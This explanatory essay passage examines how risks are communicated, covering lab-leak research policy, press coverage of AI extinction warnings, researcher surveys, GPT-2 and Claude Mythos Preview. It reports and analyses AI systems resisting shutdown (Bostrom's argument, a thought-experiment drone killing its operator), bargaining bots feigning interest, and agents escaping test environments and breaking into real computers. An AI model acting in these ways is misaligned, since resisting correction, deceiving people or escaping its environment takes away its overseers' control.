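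In the control group, belief in a laboratory origin averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 7. The laboratory article raised it by 0.40 points and the animal article lowered it by 0.33. The balanced article raised it by 0.24, though that could have been chance. Each additional point of belief was associated with 0.22 points less support for funding research on animal coronaviruses. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.22 suggests that reading the laboratory article lowered that support by about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Even that estimate assumes the belief caused the lower support, but party affiliation could explain both.

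Bolsen and colleagues also report a "conspiracy effect". People who read the laboratory article rated masks, handwashing and distancing as less necessary than the control group did, by 0.26 points. Those who read the animal article also rated them lower than the control group did, by 0.16 points, though this difference was not statistically significant. But the two groups of readers differed by only 0.10 points, about the size of the likely standard error, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the laboratory article did more harm than the animal article.

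The laboratory article also merged all the hypotheses. It described an accidental leak, a "human-created virus", research on biological weapons and a possibly deliberate release. It placed the Wuhan Institute of Virology about 300 yards from the market, although the two are on opposite sides of the river. Its effects on readers therefore can't show how a careful article about a possible accident would affect them.

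Most importantly for this dispute, Bolsen and colleagues did not measure trust in scientists. To test the first account, researchers would have to measure that trust after people read about a leak. To test the second, they would have to have one group read first that scientists have debunked the leak and later that the question is open, and have another group read from the start that it is uncertain. If dismissal reduces trust, the first group should end up trusting scientists less.

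### Whether critics of risky research gained credibility

People who had warned about laboratory accidents could claim that the pandemic had proved them right. Ebright told the Senate that scientists and policy specialists had singled out the Wuhan laboratories as dangerously risky in 2015 and 2017. Those warnings would be strongly vindicated if a leak caused the pandemic. If the pandemic began another way, the danger was still real, but the pandemic adds little evidence for it.

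The critics have gained influence over policy. In 2024 the US government combined and widened its older rules on dangerous pathogen research. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to suspend funding for potentially "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a stricter policy. NIH issued instructions that May and June (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)), and agencies suspended 40 projects.

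The U.S. government released the new policy in July 2026, more than a year later. It replaces the 2024 rules and stops federal funding for work that could seriously harm society, for example by making a pathogen more transmissible or able to infect new hosts (U.S. government, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). A single independent board must review projects that might fall under the ban, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit ban on such research (NIH, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). In August, NIH (2026) also proposed extending its laboratory safety rules from work with recombinant and synthetic genetic material to all biohazards.

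Much depended on forthcoming guidance. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for creating the board, 17 November for agencies' instructions to universities and 16 January 2027 for universities' review committees. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. The policy prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but a footnote says that possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm, which would make little sense if the prohibition were absolute.

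Influence over policy is a poor measure of credibility, because the administration that adopted the critics' cause had already declared a lab leak to be a fact. Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter rules for over a decade, fears that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. About half of the suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same feature, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. A strategist at the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

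Individual experts have changed their minds. Ashish Jha accepted a natural origin when he coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response but now says a leak is more likely, though he says nobody in the United States knows for sure. The survey by Ackerman and colleagues found little sign of such a shift among specialists as a group, since 90% expected the next pandemic to come from nature. But 42% said they would raise their estimate of the likelihood of a future research accident if investigators proved that one had caused COVID-19, and 74% said they would change their views on how to prevent a first infection.

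## Early AI-risk claims: when a familiar story replaces the argument

Unlike virologists who argued about COVID-19, early writers on AI risk were describing machines that nobody had built. Journalists who wanted to make the danger vivid had no patients or laboratories to write about, so they often turned to films. Their readers knew the films too. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports that when CBS News asked people in 2016 about several AI films, including *The Terminator*, only 19% had seen none of them.

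### The argument without the robots

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Reduced to its core, it has four premises:

1. A system's ability doesn't determine its goal. A very capable system could pursue almost anything, including something pointless.
2. People find it hard to specify a goal completely. If they leave out something they care about, the system has no reason to protect it.
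3. Whatever the goal, a system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the same goal and controlling more resources. Resisting correction is therefore useful for almost any goal.
4. A system much more capable than the people trying to correct it might resist successfully.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it makes 1,000 a day and its owners plan to switch it off tomorrow to fix a fault. It will make only 1,000 more if they succeed, but 365,000 if it can stop them for a year, and its goal gives it no reason not to stop them. Bostrom adds that human bodies are a resource, made of "conveniently located atoms". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this passage alongside one by Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI. Altman thought the most likely dangerous machine was one that "simply doesn't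 care about us much either way".

This is a conditional claim. If somebody builds such a system before anyone knows how to specify its goal or keep it correctable, the result may be an irreversible disaster. The machine doesn't have to hate anyone, be conscious or have a body for this to happen.

A report about robots that hate people describes the disaster but leaves out all four premises. Readers can then dismiss the danger by pointing out that machines have no feelings, or by picturing a robot they could unplug. The report also obscures the remedy. Researchers can work on specifying goals better and on building systems that accept correction, but besides not building it, there is little anyone can do about a machine that turns evil for no reason.

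### Shakey the robot, 1970

The argument is much older than Bostrom's book. A version of it appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a very unreliable article published in *Life* magazine in November 1970. Darrach described watching a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute roll along a corridor, find a ramp and push a block off a platform, and wrote that, with the right equipment, it could explore the moon for months without instructions. He also quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as promising a machine as intelligent as an average person in "from three to eight years".

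Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, gives many reasons to distrust Darrach's *Life* article. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said the team was switching computers throughout Darrach's visit and never showed him a demonstration. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that the robot could barely manage a straight corridor. SRI, which built the robot, makes the more modest claim in *Shakey the Robot* that it could plan routes and rearrange simple objects. The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said that Darrach had made up the prediction attributed to him.

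But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He later recalled expecting it to take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so dates from 1981. If Darrach invented the quotation, he exaggerated a real forecast by shortening its timeline. Darrach also reported that other researchers commonly said they needed 15 years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

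Darrach was more careful about why such a machine might be dangerous. He explained that an autonomous computer might write a program that overrode its ethical instructions, and that this could happen without "computer malice". He quoted Minsky as saying that switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. The article was wrong about the robot and probably about the date, but it conveyed the argument better than many later reports.

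The "three to eight years" quotation is now a standard example of AI researchers overpromising, just as *Newsweek*'s cooling article is used against climatologists. The quotation probably did little damage at the time. The histories that Muehlhauser consulted link the funding difficulties of the following years to a critical British government report and new rules on American military research. AI researchers had also made optimistic forecasts that they never disowned, and those forecasts had failed.

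### Hawking, Musk and the open letter, 2014 to 2015

In May 2014 Stephen Hawking published an article in the *Independent* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the headlines left out the earlier condition about avoiding the risks. Elon Musk had already compared developing AI to summoning a demon. As with Y2K and bird flu, some of the most frightening language came from the people giving the warning. Musk's comparison also suggested that AI would be malicious, which Bostrom's argument does not require.

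In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter focused on the benefits of AI and mentioned "pitfalls" but not extinction. An accompanying list of research topics ranged from unemployment and legal liability for self-driving cars to keeping advanced systems under control. The technology site CNET nevertheless reported that AI experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines".

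Tegmark later complained that such articles usually came with a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He joked that the articles neatly summarised the scenario AI researchers don't worry about. This was his impression, not a count, and some coverage was better. A 2015 *New York Times* article explained that Musk and Hawking feared machines that could make decisions but had no morality, which is closer to indifference than to hatred.

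Many AI researchers signed the letter, but headlines favoured Hawking and Musk, who were not AI researchers. This coverage made it easy to treat the warning as the opinion of celebrities speaking outside their field.

### What the sceptics were answering

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In talking about "evil" AI, Ng was responding to the argument as the press had reported it. His comparison with Mars raised a better objection, that nobody can usefully solve a problem so far ahead, when the technology that will cause it is still unknown. Russell replied that companies were already trying to build general AI, so the situation was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe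 there.

Ng's objection has weakened with time. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Ng may still have been right about what researchers could usefully have done in 2015, when they knew much less about how such systems would work.

Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines need not have it. This is a good answer to the film version of AI risk, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on an urge to dominate. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine without adding safeguards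 to its goal. That reply does address the argument, because LeCun was denying that goals are so hard to specify.

Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, have objected that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know what people had meant. Bostrom replies that such a machine could understand what they meant and still pursue what they had specified. Today's language models usually understand what people mean, so the dispute is now about whether training reliably makes them act on it.

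Some experts may have rejected the argument without having encountered it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only about a fifth of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the premise that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. But their lack of concern could also explain their unfamiliarity, since people who think a worry is silly seldom read about it.

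### Facebook's chatbots, 2017

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published a paper on two programs that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each program valued the items differently and scored points for what it obtained. The programs first learned from transcripts of people bargaining, then practised with each other. When the researchers let both programs adapt, their wording drifted from English into strings such as "to me to me to me", because the scoring rewarded good deals but not grammar. The researchers wanted programs that could talk to people, so they kept one program fixed while the other learned.

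About six weeks later, news sites around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language. According to one headline, the engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

The drift was a harmless example of an incomplete goal. The researchers wanted good deals in English but scored only the deals, and headlines presented this omission as a secret plot. Another result in the same paper was closer to Bostrom's concern. The programs learned to feign interest in an item they didn't value so that they could later "concede" it, although nobody had programmed them to deceive.

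### The "rogue drone", 2023

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points in simulation for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator when the operator forbade a strike, and after its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary and asked in the heading whether Skynet, the murderous computer in *The Terminator*, was already here. By early June, news outlets were reporting that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a simulated test.

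The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Apart from mentioning Skynet, this story kept the argument almost intact. The drone resisted correction because of how it scored points, not out of hatred. But the story misrepresented the evidence by presenting something Hamilton had imagined as something the Air Force had observed. The mistake began with Hamilton and the society, and reporters repeated it before checking with the Air Force. After the denial, readers could easily conclude that the danger was invented too. But a thought experiment only shows what would follow from its assumptions, so finding that nobody ran it doesn't make the argument any weaker.

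### How frightening AI coverage was

Famous episodes are a poor guide to ordinary coverage. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and record whether it was optimistic or pessimistic about AI, along with any specific hopes or concerns. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. Coverage rose sharply from 2009, several years before Hawking and Musk warned about AI.

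The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. But the whole collection contained only 231 such mentions, and the researchers counted a paragraph even if only one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs were mistakes. At a similar error rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes too.

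The study also can't show whether the *Times* reported the argument about AI risk or a film plot. The researchers gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples of losing control, so they would have counted both an article about an indifferent optimiser and one about murderous robots.

Later studies suggest that tone depends on the subject and the date. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an analysis of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI, and more negative coverage, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By contrast, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, examined 21,773 news stories, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health from the following two years. These were mostly positive and became more so. When they discussed risks at all, they mainly warned of inaccurate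 information and rarely explained how the models produce it. The press could therefore amplify the danger of extinction while playing down more ordinary dangers.

### What AI researchers said when surveyed

Surveys of AI researchers are the best evidence of whether the warnings gained or lost support among experts. Müller and Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They approached about 550 people in four groups. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on general AI, but only 10% in a Greek association of AI researchers. People who attend such conferences are more likely to take general AI seriously, so the combined result probably overrepresents their views.

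Katja Grace, whose defence of low-probability warnings appeared earlier, has since led four surveys for the research group AI Impacts. The group invites everyone who has published at leading AI conferences and whose address it can find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey. A team at University College London instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

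| Survey | Response rate | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 31% | human-level AI turning out "bad" or "extremely bad" | about 1 in 3 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 21% | an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 17% | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% | the same | median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
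| University College London | 4% | the respondent's greatest worry | 3.4% named existential risk |

The 2023 survey shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answers. One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more probable. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the mention of control probably raised the estimates. The figures suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they shouldn't be read as measurements of it.

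Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined the 2023 survey because many of its questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of those who didn't reply stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace thinks the true figure is probably lower. Even if 10% is right and all of those people would have answered below 5%, the share answering 5% or more would fall only from about 50% to about 46%, assuming the other non-respondents were similar to those who replied.

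Nobody can check whether they did. But half of the 2,778 people who replied is nearly 1,400 published AI researchers, so even if every non-respondent thought the risk was zero, it would be false to say that only outsiders such as Hawking and Musk were worried.

The London survey seems to contradict this, and Karanam calls it a "clear corrective" to extinction headlines, but it shows only that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry, not that they aren't concerned about it. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey also counted related concerns separately, with 4.0% naming the alignment and control of AI and 1.0% naming human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories, and only malicious use, misuse and misinformation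 scored higher.

Advocates have distorted these surveys as well. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-writers wrote in the *New York Times* that over 700 leading researchers took part in the 2022 survey, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The 10% figure came from a question that only 162 people received.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not released the results as of October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that opinion about policy without expecting extinction.

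Forecasters give lower probabilities, but for a different event. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A future in which people survived but permanently lost control would count in Grace's surveys but not in this one. The same article contrasts these figures with a 25% chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But Amodei had told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

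### The 2023 statement and the effect of progress

In May 2023, many of the best-known people in AI, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it kept its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* short to overcome this.

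The one-sentence statement was hard to misquote because it gave no probability, date or mechanism. The headlines that followed mostly said that experts were warning of extinction, which was fairly accurate. But the statement also left out the argument, so readers who wondered how software could kill everyone still had to supply their own story.

There is some evidence that ridicule discouraged people from speaking. In January 2016 a Washington think tank gave its annual "Luddite Award" to people who had warned of an AI apocalypse, including Hawking and Musk. The Center for AI Safety's explanation also suggests that researchers feared for their reputations, though the organisation wanted them to speak out and didn't measure how many had kept quiet. Ridicule doesn't seem to have changed what researchers privately thought. Their median estimate of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016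 and 2023.

The same figures count against the idea that publicity won researchers over, since coverage of AI had grown enormously between the surveys. They are only a rough guide, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two. Publicity may have helped in other ways, such as by attracting funding. Within days of the 2015 letter, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research, and that summer it funded 37 projects. But Musk had been recommending Bostrom's book since August 2014, so he didn't need press coverage to persuade him.

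Progress in AI better explains why some prominent views changed. Geoffrey Hinton is a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. When he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, he said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Experts' risk forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

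By 2026 reporters had real events to describe. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some development of advanced models after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of his posts drew 24 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

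The old distortions continued. Anthropic's head of alignment science responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted this correctly, then restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", shortening the period by about six years. She explained what losing control would mean by telling readers to think of Skynet or HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

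In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 80% thought it very important that the government keep it under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The poll can't show how much of this concern comes from news coverage and how much from AI's progress, because most people learn about new systems and their failures from the news. But many respondents had also used AI themselves, whereas hardly anyone who read about colliders or bird flu could compare the coverage with their own experience.

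## Charges that AI warnings are false alarms or marketing

While most Americans were telling pollsters in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast, some critics of the industry argued that its warnings were worthless. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, complains that technology executives have announced imminent dangers for years and that none has arrived. Written out in full, the charge has three premises and a conclusion:

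1. Earlier AI warnings predicted disaster from particular systems.
2. The disasters did not come.
3. The people who give the warnings gain from the alarm.
4. Present warnings therefore deserve little weight.

People who warn about AI face two accusations, that their warnings are false alarms and that the warnings are marketing. Neither implies the other, because people can sincerely raise false alarms or profit from accurate warnings.

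### GPT-2 and the phrase "too dangerous to release"

Critics who say that AI researchers have raised false alarms often cite GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text) that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could sometimes continue a prompt for a page or more in coherent English, but it also made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version because people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing.

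The next day, Cockburn (2019) reported in the *Independent* article *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* that the software was "too dangerous to make public". Cockburn then explained that OpenAI was worried about misuse, but the headline changed most of OpenAI's claim.

| Part | OpenAI's announcement | *Independent* headline |
|---|---|---|
| Event | fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | an unspecified danger |
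| System | large language models in general | this text generator |
| Certainty | "we are not sure that it is the right decision today" | too dangerous |
| Period | OpenAI would discuss the decision again in six months | none mentioned |

OpenAI helped cause the confusion. The technology site The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before publication with an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models. One researcher complained that reporters had seen the full model's results before any scientist he knew of. By the time OpenAI explained that it had been unsure GPT-2 was safe but had not known it to be dangerous, dozens of outlets had run the stronger claim that it was dangerous.

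In May OpenAI adopted what it called a "staged release", a term people now often apply to the original decision. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version had been 8% of the size of the full model and that the May version was roughly a quarter. OpenAI released a half-sized version in August and the full model in November. Before the full release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-sized one 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

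The delay may have prevented some harm in 2019, as the repairs did for Y2K, but it can't explain what happened from November onwards, when anyone could download the full model. People could then see what happened without the precaution, which was never possible with Y2K.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later. The effects had also been less serious than OpenAI expected, at least by 2024. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been producing low-grade text to make money, which was not on the list.

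Clark concludes that people in the field have a "poor record" of judging when a harm will arrive, how widespread it will be and how severe. He attributes part of the mistake to how the team imagined misuse. It had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread only once companies offered products that anybody could use. The team also ran too few experiments. It compared synthetic news with real news, but ran no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

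Withholding the model may have been counterproductive. Clark suspects that several groups built and published similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. The delay couldn't have lasted in any case, since he roughly estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024.

This is one participant's judgement, not a count of incidents, but Clark had little reason to exaggerate his own errors. If he is right, the GPT-2 episode supports only a weak form of the charge. OpenAI never predicted a disaster, but it expected ordinary misuse sooner and on a larger scale than occurred. That is a reason to discount the dates that AI developers attach to their warnings, but a poor reason to doubt that the harms they describe are possible.

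### A search for other failed predictions

In late 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount AI warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk, then looked for failed predictions. The writer noticed that published accusations of false alarms didn't cite any, and asked on Twitter for a specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong. Nobody supplied one that met this standard.

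Some of the replies came close. One cited a 2023 report in which The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, classed models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a potential existential risk if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models above the lower figure. In another reply, someone claimed that the protest group StopAI had once warned of extinction from any model above 10²³ operations and had since deleted the statement, which the writer couldn't verify. Several people mentioned GPT-2.

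The writer argues that a proposal to regulate a model isn't a prediction that it will cause a disaster, just as a fire code isn't a prediction that a particular house will burn. That is correct, but people who read that a class of models might threaten humanity, and then see such models help schoolchildren with homework, still have some reason to doubt the judgement of whoever set the threshold. The writer concedes this and calls the low threshold a mistake that contributed to a "crying-wolf effect".

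The Twitter search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the question, and the writer's followers mostly shared the writer's views. The writer also set the standard for a failed prediction and decided whether each reply met it. The standard left out vague alarm, which people can't refute but may well remember. The count of climate papers from the 1970s was sounder because it covered a fixed period and included papers on every side. The Twitter search does show that critics who say AI researchers have repeatedly predicted disaster seldom give examples, even when asked.

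### Claude Mythos Preview and its critics

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, explains that Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them, without human help. This skill could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. Anthropic therefore offered the model to roughly 50 partners to use for repairing software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

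Like the GPT-2 announcement, Anthropic's warning was about a particular kind of misuse, not a threat to humanity. The same report concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low", and a footnote states that the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes how Anthropic's warning about the model grew in press coverage. Anthropic had written only that wide release could speed up attacks. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the company's decision to limit the release a "terrifying warning sign". He wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving early, at least in this area, and that wide release would let any criminal hack any major infrastructure system.

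Newport's main objection is that the ability wasn't new. In tests published in 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws that researchers gave it. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown flaws, while the company claimed "thousands" for Mythos Preview. On a standard cybersecurity test, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport calls solid incremental progress. The improvement looks larger when measured by the share of tasks failed, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Neither measure is strong evidence about real attacks, and Newport warns that companies can tune a model to do well on such tests.

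He also draws on security researchers' reactions collected by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies. One researcher pointed out that a much-publicised attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common protections switched off and built on flaws the older model had found. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the flaws Mythos found could have been found without it.

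The objection that sounded most damaging came from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle. Fort gave eight small, cheap models code containing a flaw that Anthropic had advertised, and all eight detected it. But a reader of Newport's article pointed out that Aisle had handed the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. Fort's test left out the hard part, since Mythos Preview had to find flaws among all the code in a large program. Aisle wrote in its own report that its results are an upper limit on how well the small models would do by themselves. The reader added that Newport had counted this experiment twice by also citing the head of another AI company, who was only repeating Fort's result.

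Others found Anthropic's decision sensible. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the risks were credible and that giving trusted defenders extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join them. The number of flaws suggests that the model was useful, but it comes from Anthropic and has no comparison group, so it does not show how many of those flaws 50 organisations would have found by searching as hard with a cheaper model.

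The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provides evidence independent of the company. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. In December, the institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, unaided, in every run they completed. The tests had no active defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. Even so, models went from beating the easy network to beating the hardest in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with Newport's suggestion that Mythos Preview might be little more than an older model tuned for a few benchmarks.

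Real attacks were less dramatic. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. It judged these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Marcus had told his readers in October that American banks were "taking hits from AI agents".

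Schneier's objection has therefore held up best. Many of the attackers used cheap models that anyone can download, so the danger never depended on Mythos Preview, and keeping it from the public could only have delayed the harm. Friedman's prediction about infrastructure remains unconfirmed. But the critics who dismissed the announcement as empty publicity were wrong about what would follow, because AI became much better at breaking into computers and criminals used it. Anthropic also relaxed its restrictions. By October, qualified security professionals could apply for three levels of access to its strongest models, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains.

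### Criti-hype and the motive to exaggerate

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts and repeats its makers' exaggerated account of its power. Friedman's column is a fair example, because it treats Mythos Preview as a menace but also credits it with more than Anthropic had claimed. Jones instead uses the word for exaggerated self-criticism by the makers, who "raise alarms" to advertise how powerful their products are.

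Calling a warning criti-hype assumes that it is exaggerated, so the label can't be evidence of exaggeration. Jones's article, for example, lists loss of control among the fears that have never come to pass. But Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they were a form of lost control. Jones also believes that AI poses serious risks to infrastructure and could help to build biological weapons, and fears that hyperbole will distract from these dangers.

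Suspicion about the motives behind AI warnings is reasonable in itself. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) alleges that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill everyone, because attention brings investment. He offers no count of such announcements. Still, a company that says its product is too powerful to sell is also making a claim about how powerful the product is.

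If a company warns about 90% of its dangerous models and only 10% of its harmless ones, a warning is nine times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, which makes it strong evidence of danger. If publicity tempts the company to warn about 80% of its harmless models too, the ratio falls to 90 to 80, and a warning is only very weak evidence of danger. It still isn't evidence of safety, so a reader who discounts it should return to their earlier belief rather than conclude that the model is harmless because the company is greedy.

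An independent test is useful even if Anthropic wants attention, because that motive doesn't make a government laboratory's simulated network any easier to break into. The company can still influence the result by choosing what outside testers may see and publish. Newport recommends discounting the companies' claims almost entirely until somebody verifies them, which is sound advice if it also applies to the critics' claims. Aisle, whose test seemed to undercut the claims about Mythos Preview, has a commercial interest too, because it sells its own security system.

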